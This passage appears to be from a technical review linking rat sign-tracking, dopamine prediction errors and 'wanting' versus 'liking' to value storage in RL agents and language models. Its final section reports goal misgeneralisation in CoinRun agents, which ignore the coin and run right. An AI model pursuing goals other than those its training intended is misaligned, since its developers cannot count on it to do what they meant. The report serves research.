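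The experiment also did not isolate the effect of visits to the tray. Within each group, more time in the tray was associated with larger dopamine responses to the pellet, but it accounted for only 12% of the variation with long waits and 8% with short ones. Longer spacing between rewards may also speed up learning from each reward, as the retrospective account of dopamine proposes. Eshel and Steinberg suggest removing the tray between trials. If the length of the wait then made no difference to behaviour, empty visits would be the likely cause of the original difference. They also suggest testing the same rats with both waiting times.

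### What the simulations matched and missed

Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, simulated the new experiment with the model of Lesaint and colleagues. They represented a long wait between trials by cutting the tray's value by 10%, and a short wait by cutting it by 1%. If a rat went to the tray only to eat, their learning rate of 0.03 would make the tray's value settle at about 0.21 with long waits and 0.75 with short ones. The pellet would then produce a prediction error of about 0.79 with long waits and 0.25 with short ones.

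In simulations by Cinotti and colleagues, long waits increased sign-tracking and raised the errors at both the lever and the pellet. But to get the result at the pellet, they had to change the model so that a rat eating a pellet compares it with the value of the tray, even if the rat was gnawing the lever a moment earlier. This change fits the results from Lee's long-wait rats, but it makes the original finding harder to explain, because Flagel's sign-trackers also had fairly long waits (about 90 seconds) and their response to the pellet faded.

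The model also differed from the rats in other ways. With short waits, the simulated response to the lever fell slightly over training, whereas the rats' response stayed about the same. When Cinotti and colleagues let the simulated rats make two choices during each lever presentation, they visited the tray more often in the second half, whereas real rats with short waits went to the tray first and then to the lever. The researchers suggest that the real rats were uncertain about the lever's value and went to investigate it, but the model does not include this kind of curiosity.

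In the simulations, a rat with only the model-free system changed its behaviour with the length of the wait, while a rat with only the model-based system hardly did. The waiting experiment therefore supports separate values for the lever and the tray, but it provides little evidence for a second, model-based system, which is the part of the theory that explains how goal-trackers learn without dopamine.

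### When the food loses its value

Devaluation is a more direct test, and Kaveri and Nakahara proposed using it to choose between their model and the two-system account. An experimenter makes the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then presents the lever again without food. A goal-tracker that works out where to go from what it expects should stop going to the tray, while a sign-tracker drawn by a stored value should keep going to the lever until it has learned otherwise.

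*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* reports that sign-trackers keep approaching the cue after the reward has become less palatable or stopped coming, while goal-trackers adjust more readily. Cinotti and colleagues cite three studies in which sign-trackers were less sensitive to devaluation, but also a later one by Derman and colleagues that disputes the finding. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* describes the Derman group's account, in which sign-tracking depends on what the rat expects and does respond to devaluation.

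The salt experiments make it hard to believe that sign-tracking always depends on a stored value. A rat may store both a general value for a cue and a record of the particular food it predicts, with training and circumstances determining which one governs its approach. Goal-trackers could also be more flexible even if both groups use the same learning systems. Putting the head in the tray is very close to eating, so, like opening the flap in Balleine's experiments, it may be more sensitive to the food's current value than gnawing a lever is.

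### Sign-trackers among people

The human version of the task measures where people look. In the version that *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* describes, an image at the top of a screen predicts a coin that will appear elsewhere. Some people look mostly at the image, and others look mostly at the place where the coin will appear. In 2020, Schad and colleagues combined this kind of measure with brain scans. They reported a reward prediction error in the brain activity of sign-trackers that they could not detect in goal-trackers. Goal-trackers had a stronger state prediction error. This error measures how surprising the next event is, whether good or bad, and a model-based learner can use it to improve its model.

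This matches the division of labour that Lesaint and colleagues proposed, but in humans and with a different method. However, brain scans of this kind measure blood flow, which is only indirectly related to dopamine, and a person glancing at a picture is committing to much less than a rat gnawing a lever. The review also cites modelling of a Pavlovian-instrumental transfer task in which human sign-trackers updated cue values more slowly than other people but did not give them more weight. If this result holds up, the weight ω does not fully account for the difference between the two groups, and learning rates, on which Kaveri and Nakahara's model depends, may also matter.

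### Dopamine at the lever and at the pellet

Flupenthixol acts for a whole session, so it cannot show which dopamine signal sign-trackers need, but optogenetics can. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* cites an experiment in which silencing dopamine neurons while the cue was present disrupted the development of sign-tracking but spared goal-tracking. The simplest prediction-error account, in which the burst when the lever appears drives learning about whatever came before the lever, does not easily explain this result. The result fits the idea that the burst helps draw the rat to the lever, although a rat that never approaches may also miss the chance to learn.

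Sara Morrison's laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh silenced the neurons when the pellet arrived instead. According to Neuroscience News' 2025 article *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors*, this prevented rats from learning to sign-track but did not affect goal-tracking. Some of the rats became sign-trackers a few days after the silencing stopped. On each trial, the light that silenced the neurons came on only after the rat had had its chance to approach the lever, so it could not have suppressed approach directly, as a drug might. This is the best evidence that a dopamine signal at the reward trains the attraction to the cue, and it resolves much of the doubt about performance in the flupenthixol experiment.

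Extra stimulation at the pellet did not make rats learn to sign-track faster, but when it ended, their progress stalled for several days. Morrison compares this to giving a bigger reward and then taking half of it away. Prediction-error learning can explain the stall. If the pellet and the stimulation were each worth 1 and the lever's value had reached 1.5, a pellet alone would produce an error of −0.5, and the value would have to fall before it could rise again. But by the same arithmetic, the lever's value should have grown faster while the stimulation lasted. Morrison suggests that the brain adjusts its learning rate to the size of the available rewards, which would account for both results but adds a mechanism that none of these models contains.

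The experiments provide less evidence about what trains goal-trackers. One candidate is acetylcholine, which supports attention in the cortex. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* reports that sign-trackers have less cortical acetylcholine than goal-trackers during attention tasks, and that drugs blocking acetylcholine's action can prevent goal-tracking from developing.

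## What a reinforcement-learning agent stores, and when its parts can be told apart

Researchers can only infer what a rat stores, but in an artificial agent the training algorithm determines which quantities exist, how long they last and whether they affect behaviour. These properties vary with the agent's design.

### What remains after training

A Q-learning agent stores a value for each action in each state, or a neural network that computes these values. It takes the action with the highest value or chooses by a softmax rule, which makes higher-valued actions more probable. The agent stops computing the reward prediction error, δ, when training ends, but it needs the action values for as long as it acts. The same values therefore predict reward and drive behaviour, as in McClure and colleagues' model.

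Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, keeps the two jobs apart. Developers have used it widely to train language models, where each action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the critic in such training as an extra copy of the model that predicts a value at every token. The critic never chooses a token. Its predictions go into the advantages that train the policy, usually through a weighted sum of prediction errors:

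$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the advantage is the next δ, so it depends heavily on the critic. At 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, so the advantage is the reward received minus the value predicted at the start.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) say in *Don't throw away your value model!* that most developers deploy only the policy after training, and often neither save nor release the critic. Their own program keeps the critic. It looks several tokens ahead, uses the critic to score the possible partial texts, and favours tokens that lead to high scores. When the task was to continue a gloomy sentence cheerfully, the success rate was 34 percentage points higher with the critic than with the policy alone, without further training of either network. The same stored V can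 therefore have a large influence on behaviour or none, depending on whether the agent uses it to choose its actions.

A critic can also be poor while the policy improves. *VinePPO* (2024) examined PPO's critic during training on mathematics problems. The critic's accuracy rose only gradually, to 65%, and for most of the training it was little better than chance at identifying the best next step.

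Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The standard version also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The average estimates the prompt's value under the current policy, but the algorithm discards it after the update. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. The proof concerns the training calculation and doesn't show that the finished network stores such a quantity.

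Dropping the critic frees close to half the memory a training run needs, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide. Open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek trained its R1 model without one, though critics have recently begun to return. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which does not, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. With larger batches, GRPO often caught up or overtook it, although PPO kept its lead in some of the harder simulated control tasks. Good performance is therefore no evidence that an agent stores V or ever did.

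In the mathematics runs, Wei and colleagues also gave the critic, but not the policy, the reference answer and a solution. This critic's V depends on information that the policy lacks, so the policy could not be acting on a copy of that V.

| Agent | Needed in order to act | Needed only for training |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Action values | δ |
| PPO | Policy | Critic, δ, advantages |
| PPO with the critic kept for search | Policy and critic | δ, advantages |
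| GRPO | Policy | Group average, advantages |
| Model-based planner | Model of what leads to what, and of what is rewarding | Errors that correct the model |

### Conflicting translations of "wanting" and "liking"

Several writers have matched the psychological terms to parts of these agents, but they disagree on the matches. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, tentatively suggests that the reward r triggers "liking", δ drives learning, and the learned action inclinations can trigger "wanting", depending on the organism's state. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, an online essay, similarly equates "liking" with how reinforcement feels and "wanting" with how the motivation to act feels. Reinforcement ties an action to a context, so a person can crave popcorn when entering a cinema but not a car dealership, even if they would enjoy it equally in both.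 The essay acknowledges that formal research does not take this view.

Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, follows the philosopher Richard Holton and Kent Berridge in treating the critic as the "liking" system and the actor as the "wanting" system. McClure and colleagues, however, equated incentive salience, or "wanting," with expected future reward, which is the critic's output, so the two accounts classify that output differently.

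Timing supports Tomasik's choice of r for "liking". Pleasure in a reward comes when the reward does, whereas a trained critic's output is already high at the cue. Campero adds that "liking" is often tied to immediate sensations and "wanting" to long-run consequences, which makes the critic an odd match for "liking", because it estimates long-run reward. But r is an imperfect match too, because most artificial agents receive the same r for the same event every time, while rats came to "like" strong salt when they needed sodium.

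*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a third candidate, the advantage, as the Pavlovian component of an artificial agent. This does not explain why a rat gnaws a lever when gnawing earns it nothing extra, because such an action has no positive advantage.

Treating the actor's preferences as "wanting" is more promising, because they drive behaviour. But they can't explain a sudden change in what attracts an animal unless the actor also receives the animal's bodily state as an input and has learned how to use it. These translations are only labels unless the parts lead to different predictions, and in several common arrangements they don't.

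### When one error trains two stores

Suppose an agent stores both a value for a cue, V, and a readiness to approach it, u. Both start at 0, and the same error trains them at different rates:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha_c\,\delta \qquad\qquad u \leftarrow u + \alpha_a\,\delta$$

After any number of trials, V is α_c times the sum of all the errors and u is α_a times the same sum. Therefore

$$u = \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_c}\,V$$

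With α_c at 0.5, α_a at 0.1 and a pellet worth 1, the first three errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. V rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and u rises to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. If the next pellet does not arrive, the error of −0.875 halves both. The readiness to approach, u, is always a fifth of the value, V, so an experimenter who measures approach cannot tell which of the two numbers the agent used. A separate store of attraction makes no observable difference here unless someone can change one number without changing the other.

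The proportionality depends on strict conditions, and most real agents break at least one of them:

- **Starting at zero.** A language model begins reinforcement learning with preferences from earlier training. Its u is then the old preference plus a multiple of V.
- **One response.** Suppose the agent can go to the lever or the tray, and each error changes only the response just made. If it goes to the lever on trials 1 and 3 and to the tray on trial 2, its readiness is 0.125 for the lever and 0.05 for the tray. Had it made the opposite choices, these numbers would be reversed, but V would be 0.875 in both cases.
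- **Linear updates.** PPO stops strengthening an action once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion, say 20%, since the agent collected the data. The critic can go on learning from the same data. Collins and Frank's model updates G and N by multiplication. With a learning rate of 0.2, an error of 0.5 followed by one of −0.5 returns V to where it began but leaves both weights 1% smaller, and after 50 such pairs both have shrunk from 1 to about 0.6.
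- **The same features.** If the critic can see whether the feeder is loaded and the actor can only hear the tone, V might be 1 with a loaded feeder and 0 with an empty one, while the readiness to approach is the same for both.

Even an agent with a single network does not necessarily meet the last condition. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes versions of PPO in which the actor and critic share their early layers and versions in which they are separate. When they share layers, both use the same features, but the policy and value objectives can still favor different changes to those layers.

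The standard softmax actor departs from proportionality even more. Each update raises the preference for the action just taken and lowers the others by the same total amount. The sum of the preferences therefore stays constant however high V climbs, and if only one action is possible, its preference never changes.

A simple conditioning task, in which experimenters score one response to one cue, therefore comes closest to the conditions under which the two stores look identical. Adding responses makes the stores easier to distinguish.

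### A gain on every value

Incentive salience might instead be the stored value multiplied by a gain κ. In a softmax policy, the probability of an action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\kappa Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\kappa Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

The temperature, τ, sets how random the choices are. At a lower temperature, the agent chooses the best action more often. Only the ratio κ/τ affects behaviour, so doubling the gain, κ, has the same effect as halving the temperature. Similarly, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) point out in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that rescaling the rewards can eliminate the temperature in training.

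Suppose an agent chooses between a lever for food and a lever for water:

| | Value used for food | Value used for water | Temperature | Chance of choosing food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Gain of 2 on both | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Temperature halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Gain of 3 on water only | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 27% |

No positive temperature can make the agent prefer the option with the lower stored value, so the last row is evidence of a gain on a particular reward. This is why the salt experiments, in which the rats' response to only one lever changed, are informative. A drug that makes an animal pursue its best option more consistently could be acting on either the values or the randomness of choice. The additive gain that Zhang and colleagues use for changes of sign is harder still to detect if it applies to every action, because adding the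 same amount to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Further training could separate a general gain from a temperature if the gain also enters the prediction error. For example, suppose a cue with a stored value of 1 comes just before a reward of 1. If the gain κ rises from 1 to 2 and the error becomes r − κV, the reward produces an error of −1. V then falls to 0.5, which brings κV back to 1, and the cue loses its extra attraction. The effect of a lower temperature would last. If the gain acts only when the agent chooses, further training would not separate the two either.

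### What a policy shows about value

Designers often give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, or a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. With a bonus for variety, Schulman and colleagues' equations reduce to a simple form for the best possible policy:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

Here V(s) includes the bonus and equals τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The right-hand side is the advantage divided by the temperature, so an observer who knows every action probability can recover the advantages up to the unknown scale τ, but not V.

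An agent with a temperature of 0.5 chooses between two levers in each of two rooms. The levers have values of 1 and 0.5 in the first room, and 10 and 9.5 in the second. The agent picks the better lever 73% of the time in both rooms, but V is about 1.16 in the first and 10.16 in the second.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this. For any policy of this kind and any choice of state values, exactly one set of rewards makes those values correct and the policy optimal. They explain this by counting. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing ten correspond to the values of the ten states.

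If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour shows which action has the highest value but not by how much, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

More varied observations can solve the problem. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify the rewards, apart from a constant, by watching the agent pursue them with two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. In the example, an experimenter could build a corridor with a door to each room. If γ is 0.9 and passing through a door earns nothing, the agent will almost always choose the second room. The experimenter can infer that the second room has the higher value, but only by knowing that the doors carry no reward. An extra reward of 8.1 for entering the first room would make the agent indifferent.

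The formula describes an agent that has learned perfectly. When developers train a language model with a penalty for departing from the original model, the change in each token's log-probability should likewise be proportional to the token's advantage. In practice, the change will also reflect incomplete training and how the network generalises, so it is at best a rough measure of advantage.

### Changing the values and keeping the behaviour

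A designer can also change V deliberately without changing what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

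where the potential, Φ, can be any function of the state. They also showed that this is the only kind of added reward that is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

Suppose an agent that hears a tone can go to the tray, which earns 1, or groom, which earns 0, and either action ends the trial. Without shaping, the tone has a value of 1. Now set Φ at 2 for the tone and 0 for everything else, with γ at 0.9. Entering the tone state earns an extra 1.8 and leaving it costs 2:

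| | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going to the tray | 1 | −1 |
| Value of grooming | 0 | −2 |
| V(tone) | 1 | −1 |
| Worth of a move that brings on the tone | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The agent still goes to the tray, and it would work just as hard to bring on the tone. The −1 from its critic therefore does not mean that the tone repels it.

Even watching the agent learn may not reveal which values it stores. Wiewiora (2011) showed this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing a Q-learning agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with every action value higher by Φ. Given the same experiences, their values change by the same amounts at every step. Under greedy or softmax choice, their action probabilities are identical throughout, even though their stored values always differ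 by Φ.

As with the two rooms, an amount that depends only on the state changes the value of every action in that state equally, so it cancels out when the agent compares those actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this for softmax policies.

Campero reports an alternative account of "liking" by Peter Dayan, in which it is an early, provisional estimate of something's long-run worth and acts as a shaping potential. A sweet taste would then help the animal learn before the nutritional benefit arrives, without changing which food it should eventually prefer. By Wiewiora's result, a simple Q-learner with this kind of "liking" would behave just like one that started with higher initial value estimates for sweet things, so telling them apart would require looking at their internal signals.

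### Storing what will come apart from what it is worth

Successor features, which generalise the successor representation, avoid several of these problems because a designer can inspect and change each part of the value. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by describing each event with a list of features, φ, and each feature's present worth with a list of weights, w. The reward is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, or φ·w. The agent learns how much of each feature to expect after an action, discounted in the usual way:

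$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

The agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, with a separate error for each feature. Barreto and colleagues give thirst and hunger as examples of changes in w.

Let the two features be salt and sugar. An agent learns that the salt lever brings one unit of salt, the sugar lever one unit of sugar, and a third lever neither:

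| | Stored ψ (salt, sugar) | Value when w = (−1, 1) | Value when w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt lever | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| Sugar lever | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Third lever | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Changing one weight immediately makes the salt lever attractive and leaves ψ and the values of the other levers unchanged. If the agent also kept a conventional V from training, V would still be −1 while the value guiding its choice was 1, so the two quantities would be clearly distinct.

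The result depends on where w comes from. A program can receive the new weights directly, much as a rat might receive them from an innate circuit. If the program has to learn them from rewards, as Barreto and colleagues also allow, it must encounter the salt first and has no advantage on the first trial.

The stored predictions are also specific to the policy the agent followed in training. Suppose salt lies behind a door, and during training the agent learned to open the door and then turn back. Its ψ for opening the door predicts no salt. When the agent becomes short of sodium, the new weight multiplies a prediction of 0, so the door remains unattractive. Robinson and Berridge's rats could not refuse the salt, because the solution went into their mouths whatever they did. Repeating the experiment with rats that could refuse the salt during training would be a good test of whether rats use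 successor features or plan afresh.

Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store predictions for several policies and, in each state, take the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. If one of those policies had involved drinking the salt, the agent could use that policy's predictions. They prove that the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored one when the value estimates are exact. With errors of up to ε, it could fall short by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). For errors of 0.05 and a γ of 0.9, that is 1, or a whole pellet, so the guarantee can be weak.

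The features can themselves be rewards, as *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows. The design then closely resembles the model in *Reward Bases*. That model needs far less memory than a successor representation. In a room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stores 108 numbers, while a successor representation stores 1,296.

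The model also predicts that different dopamine neurons will favour different rewards. Millidge and colleagues, who proposed it, reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that expected either juice or banana. In seven of the neurons, the effect of a reward's value on firing depended on whether it was juice or banana. The sample is small, but this kind of evidence could support the idea that a brain makes separate predictions for different rewards.

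Another design feeds the agent's needs into the network as an extra input. In *Neural networks with motivation* (2019), the action value depends on a motivation μ as well as on the state. The published version, *Neural Networks With Motivation*, uses salt as an example. The salt's worth is μ times its amount, and μ is normally −1 but becomes 1 after a low-sodium diet. Such an agent can also learn how its needs will change, for example that eating will reduce its hunger. But if it has trained only with μ at −1 for salt, its training doesn't determine what the network will compute when μ is 1, so it may or may not generalise correctly. A successor-feature agent, by contrast, revalues the lever by multiplication.

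### Four tests for artificial agents

The behavioural tests developed for animals apply to these agents too. Conditioned reinforcement is particularly useful because it can show whether an agent was trained with a critic. In this test, the agent gets a new button that switches on a cue with a learned value of 1 but delivers no reward. In Q-learning, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the first press produces an error of 0.9 and raises the value of pressing to 0.45. No reward follows the cue, so the cue's value drops to 0.5. A second press produces no error, and after that the value of pressing falls, so the agent should press for a while and then stop.

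In PPO the effect depends on λ. If the cue lasts one step and the value of the starting state is 0, the advantage of pressing is 0.9(1 − λ), which is 0.9 when λ is 0, 0.045 when λ is 0.95, and 0 when λ is 1. A longer cue gives the critic's prediction more weight. With γ at 1, λ at 0.99 and a cue that lasts 100 steps, the advantage is 0.63 if the critic keeps predicting 1 until the end. In GRPO the advantage is always 0, because every attempt earns zero reward.

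In the test with a distant cue, the reward should arrive in a fixed place away from the cue. If a detour to the cue delays the reward, an ordinary agent will learn to go straight to the reward. An agent that assigns separate values to objects, like the model-free part of Lesaint and colleagues' model, could go to the cue instead. Experimenters would need to vary the positions of the cue and reward during training, because an agent that has always found rewards beside cues might approach the cue out of habit.

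None of the standard designs produces Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. A designer could add it by letting a cue's V raise the gain on all action values while the cue is present, but this would affect behaviour in the same way as lowering the temperature. The cue would strengthen whichever response was already best, even one that earned a different reward. To limit the effect to responses that earn the same reward, the agent would have to store which reward the cue predicts.

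The table below gives predictions derived from the equations, not experimental observations. They assume that the agent has never trained in its new state of need, that the detour to the cue delays the reward, and that a network does not happen to generalise from one situation to another. Where the weights are frozen, they also assume that the agent cannot use memory of recent events to adapt.

| Architecture (all entries derived, not observed) | Revaluation without retraining | Cue placed away from the reward | Conditioned reinforcement | Transfer |
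|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, still training | No | Goes to the reward | Yes, but fades | No |
| PPO, still training | No | Goes to the reward | Yes if λ is below 1, but fades | No |
| PPO policy alone, weights frozen | No | Goes to the reward | No | No |
| PPO policy and critic with search, weights frozen | No | Goes to the reward | Yes, if the search can foresee the cue, and does not fade | No |
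| GRPO, still training | No | Goes to the reward | No | No |
| Q-learning with a general gain | Preferences become stronger or weaker but keep their order | Goes to the reward | Yes, but fades | Only if the cue itself raises the gain |
| Separate values for objects, still training | No | Can approach the cue | Yes, but fades | No |
| Successor features, with w supplied | Yes, if the stored policies would obtain the reward | Goes to the reward | Yes, in line with present needs, but fades | No |
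| Model-based planner, with present needs supplied | Yes | Goes to the reward | Yes, until it learns that this cue brings nothing | Only if the cue changes what it expects the response to earn |

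## What has been measured inside trained networks

Those predictions come from the equations of each design, but a trained network may lack the quantities its training algorithm used, and it may contain others. Researchers can decode a quantity by training a small separate program, called a probe, to predict it from the network's internal activity. Like recording from a rat's neurons, this shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. Researchers can also alter the activity and see how behaviour changes. This resembles a lesion or stimulation, and behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to the quantity of interest.

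### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for both learned value and prediction errors in language models. For each token, every layer passes a long list of numbers to the next layer. Xu and colleagues call each position in this list a neuron.

The value probe reads the activations from one layer and outputs a single number, V. It was trained by temporal-difference learning while the language model stayed fixed. During an answer, the error was γV for the current token minus V for the previous one. At the end, it was the reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the last V. The probe is therefore like a critic trained afterwards, and its use of temporal-difference learning is no evidence that the language model learned that way.

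The researchers then ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. The researchers call the remaining neurons value neurons. However, the removed neurons might contain the same information. Training a new probe on those would show whether the information is concentrated in the value neurons.

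Before a model had written anything, its value neurons predicted only modestly well whether it would answer correctly. In about 67% of pairs, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, they ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong, compared with 50% for guessing and 62% for question length alone. At the end of an answer, their accuracy at this ranking was mostly above 80%.

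Xu and colleagues set value neurons to zero in a model with seven billion parameters, altering 1% of the neurons in one layer at a time. They then measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The unaltered model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons with a high general importance score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
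| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Removing neurons that a similar probe had used to predict the next token did no harm. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also had little effect on factual recall, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. The researchers take this as a sign that the value neurons may be specific to reward.

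The length of the answers could also explain the difference. If a mathematics solution takes 300 tokens and the damage gives each token a 0.24% chance of ruining the solution, accuracy would fall from 75% to 37%. With the same risk per token, accuracy on a ten-token factual answer would fall by only about one percentage point. Removing the neurons while the model copies out a long passage would test this, because copying needs little assessment of whether an answer will succeed.

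Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. They did not test models with more than 32 billion parameters or tasks where reward is hard to obtain. They use the biological names as analogies for computational role, which do not establish that the neurons correspond to brain cells.

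To find "dopamine" neurons, Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If three in ten completions succeed before a paragraph and eight in ten after it, the paragraph has an error of about 0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors from the model's activity. They kept only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. Even then, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across layers (1 is perfect), and it was 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1. Their plots of a single neuron show clear peaks at important steps and troughs at mistakes, but these are selected examples.

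Using the second probe to choose among four candidate next steps still gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. The researchers' search program made the choice, much as a search program does when a developer keeps PPO's critic for search, so the improvement does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads when it works alone.

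Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created the value neurons. Xu and colleagues compared one model before this training with two versions of it afterward. Their overlap scores imply that about 44% of the top 1% of neurons were the same before and after, compared with 1% by chance.

### Whether the error signal teaches

Stimulating a rat's dopamine neurons when a reward arrives can change what the rat does a day later. Activity in the model's "dopamine" neurons has no comparable lasting effect, because answering doesn't change the model's weights. Training does change them, but the training program computes the errors or advantages itself and does not read them from these neurons. Xu and colleagues decoded a change in expected success, which a probe could find in any network that tracks its probability of success. The signal might still affect the rest of the answer, for example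 by making the model abandon a bad approach. Testing this would require altering the "dopamine" neurons, but the experiments on accuracy altered the value neurons.

A language model can also learn within a prompt, without any change to its weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence of a teaching role in this kind of learning. Llama 3 70B played 30 rounds of a game, with the earlier rounds in its prompt. In each round, a first choice, left or right, earned nothing but led to one of two states, where a second choice earned a reward. Llama often found the best strategy. A Q-learning model that took later rewards into account fitted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards.

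Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activity as a set of features, few of which are active at once. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learning model, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Switching this feature off made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner, while switching off the feature least related to the error did not have the same effect on that resemblance. Forcing the error-related feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the match between subsequent activity and both action values and errors.

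This result is expected if the feature helped the model learn, but the researchers altered the activity just before each choice, so the change may have interfered with choosing instead. Giving a rat a dopamine blocker throughout a session creates the same ambiguity. Altering the feature only while the model reads the reward, and not at the next choice, would help separate the two effects. Llama can also reread every earlier round, so it may recalculate the values each time instead of storing them between rounds.

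The same method also found error signals in a task with no reward. Demircan and colleagues showed Llama a long random walk among 15 named places, arranged in three clusters. The model learned to predict which places could follow which, and its features matched the successor representation and the errors that would train that representation. These errors resemble those that dopamine seems to carry when rats learn that one neutral cue follows another. They could train a record of what leads to what, which a rat needs for the salt test. However, this experiment did not change the value of any place.

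### Actors and critics that generalise differently

Agents with a separate critic allow a more direct comparison, because the critic outputs V explicitly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

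The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to it. A further test suggested that the actor and critic had different mistaken goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right.

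In training, the critic learned to predict how much reward was coming, and a nearby wall was a good predictor. The actor learned to pick actions, and moving right was a good choice at almost every point, so any rule that produced those choices would have worked. The same prediction error trained both the critic's value estimate, V, and the actor's tendency to act, but the two stopped matching as soon as the agent was somewhere new.

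This result is the clearest evidence in an artificial agent for a second store alongside V. It also counts against treating V as the attraction in agents of this type, since the agent left the place where its critic's output was highest. The researchers read that output directly and changed the game, not the network's activity. They tested the agent in an unfamiliar situation, so the result does not show that the actor and critic disagreed during training.

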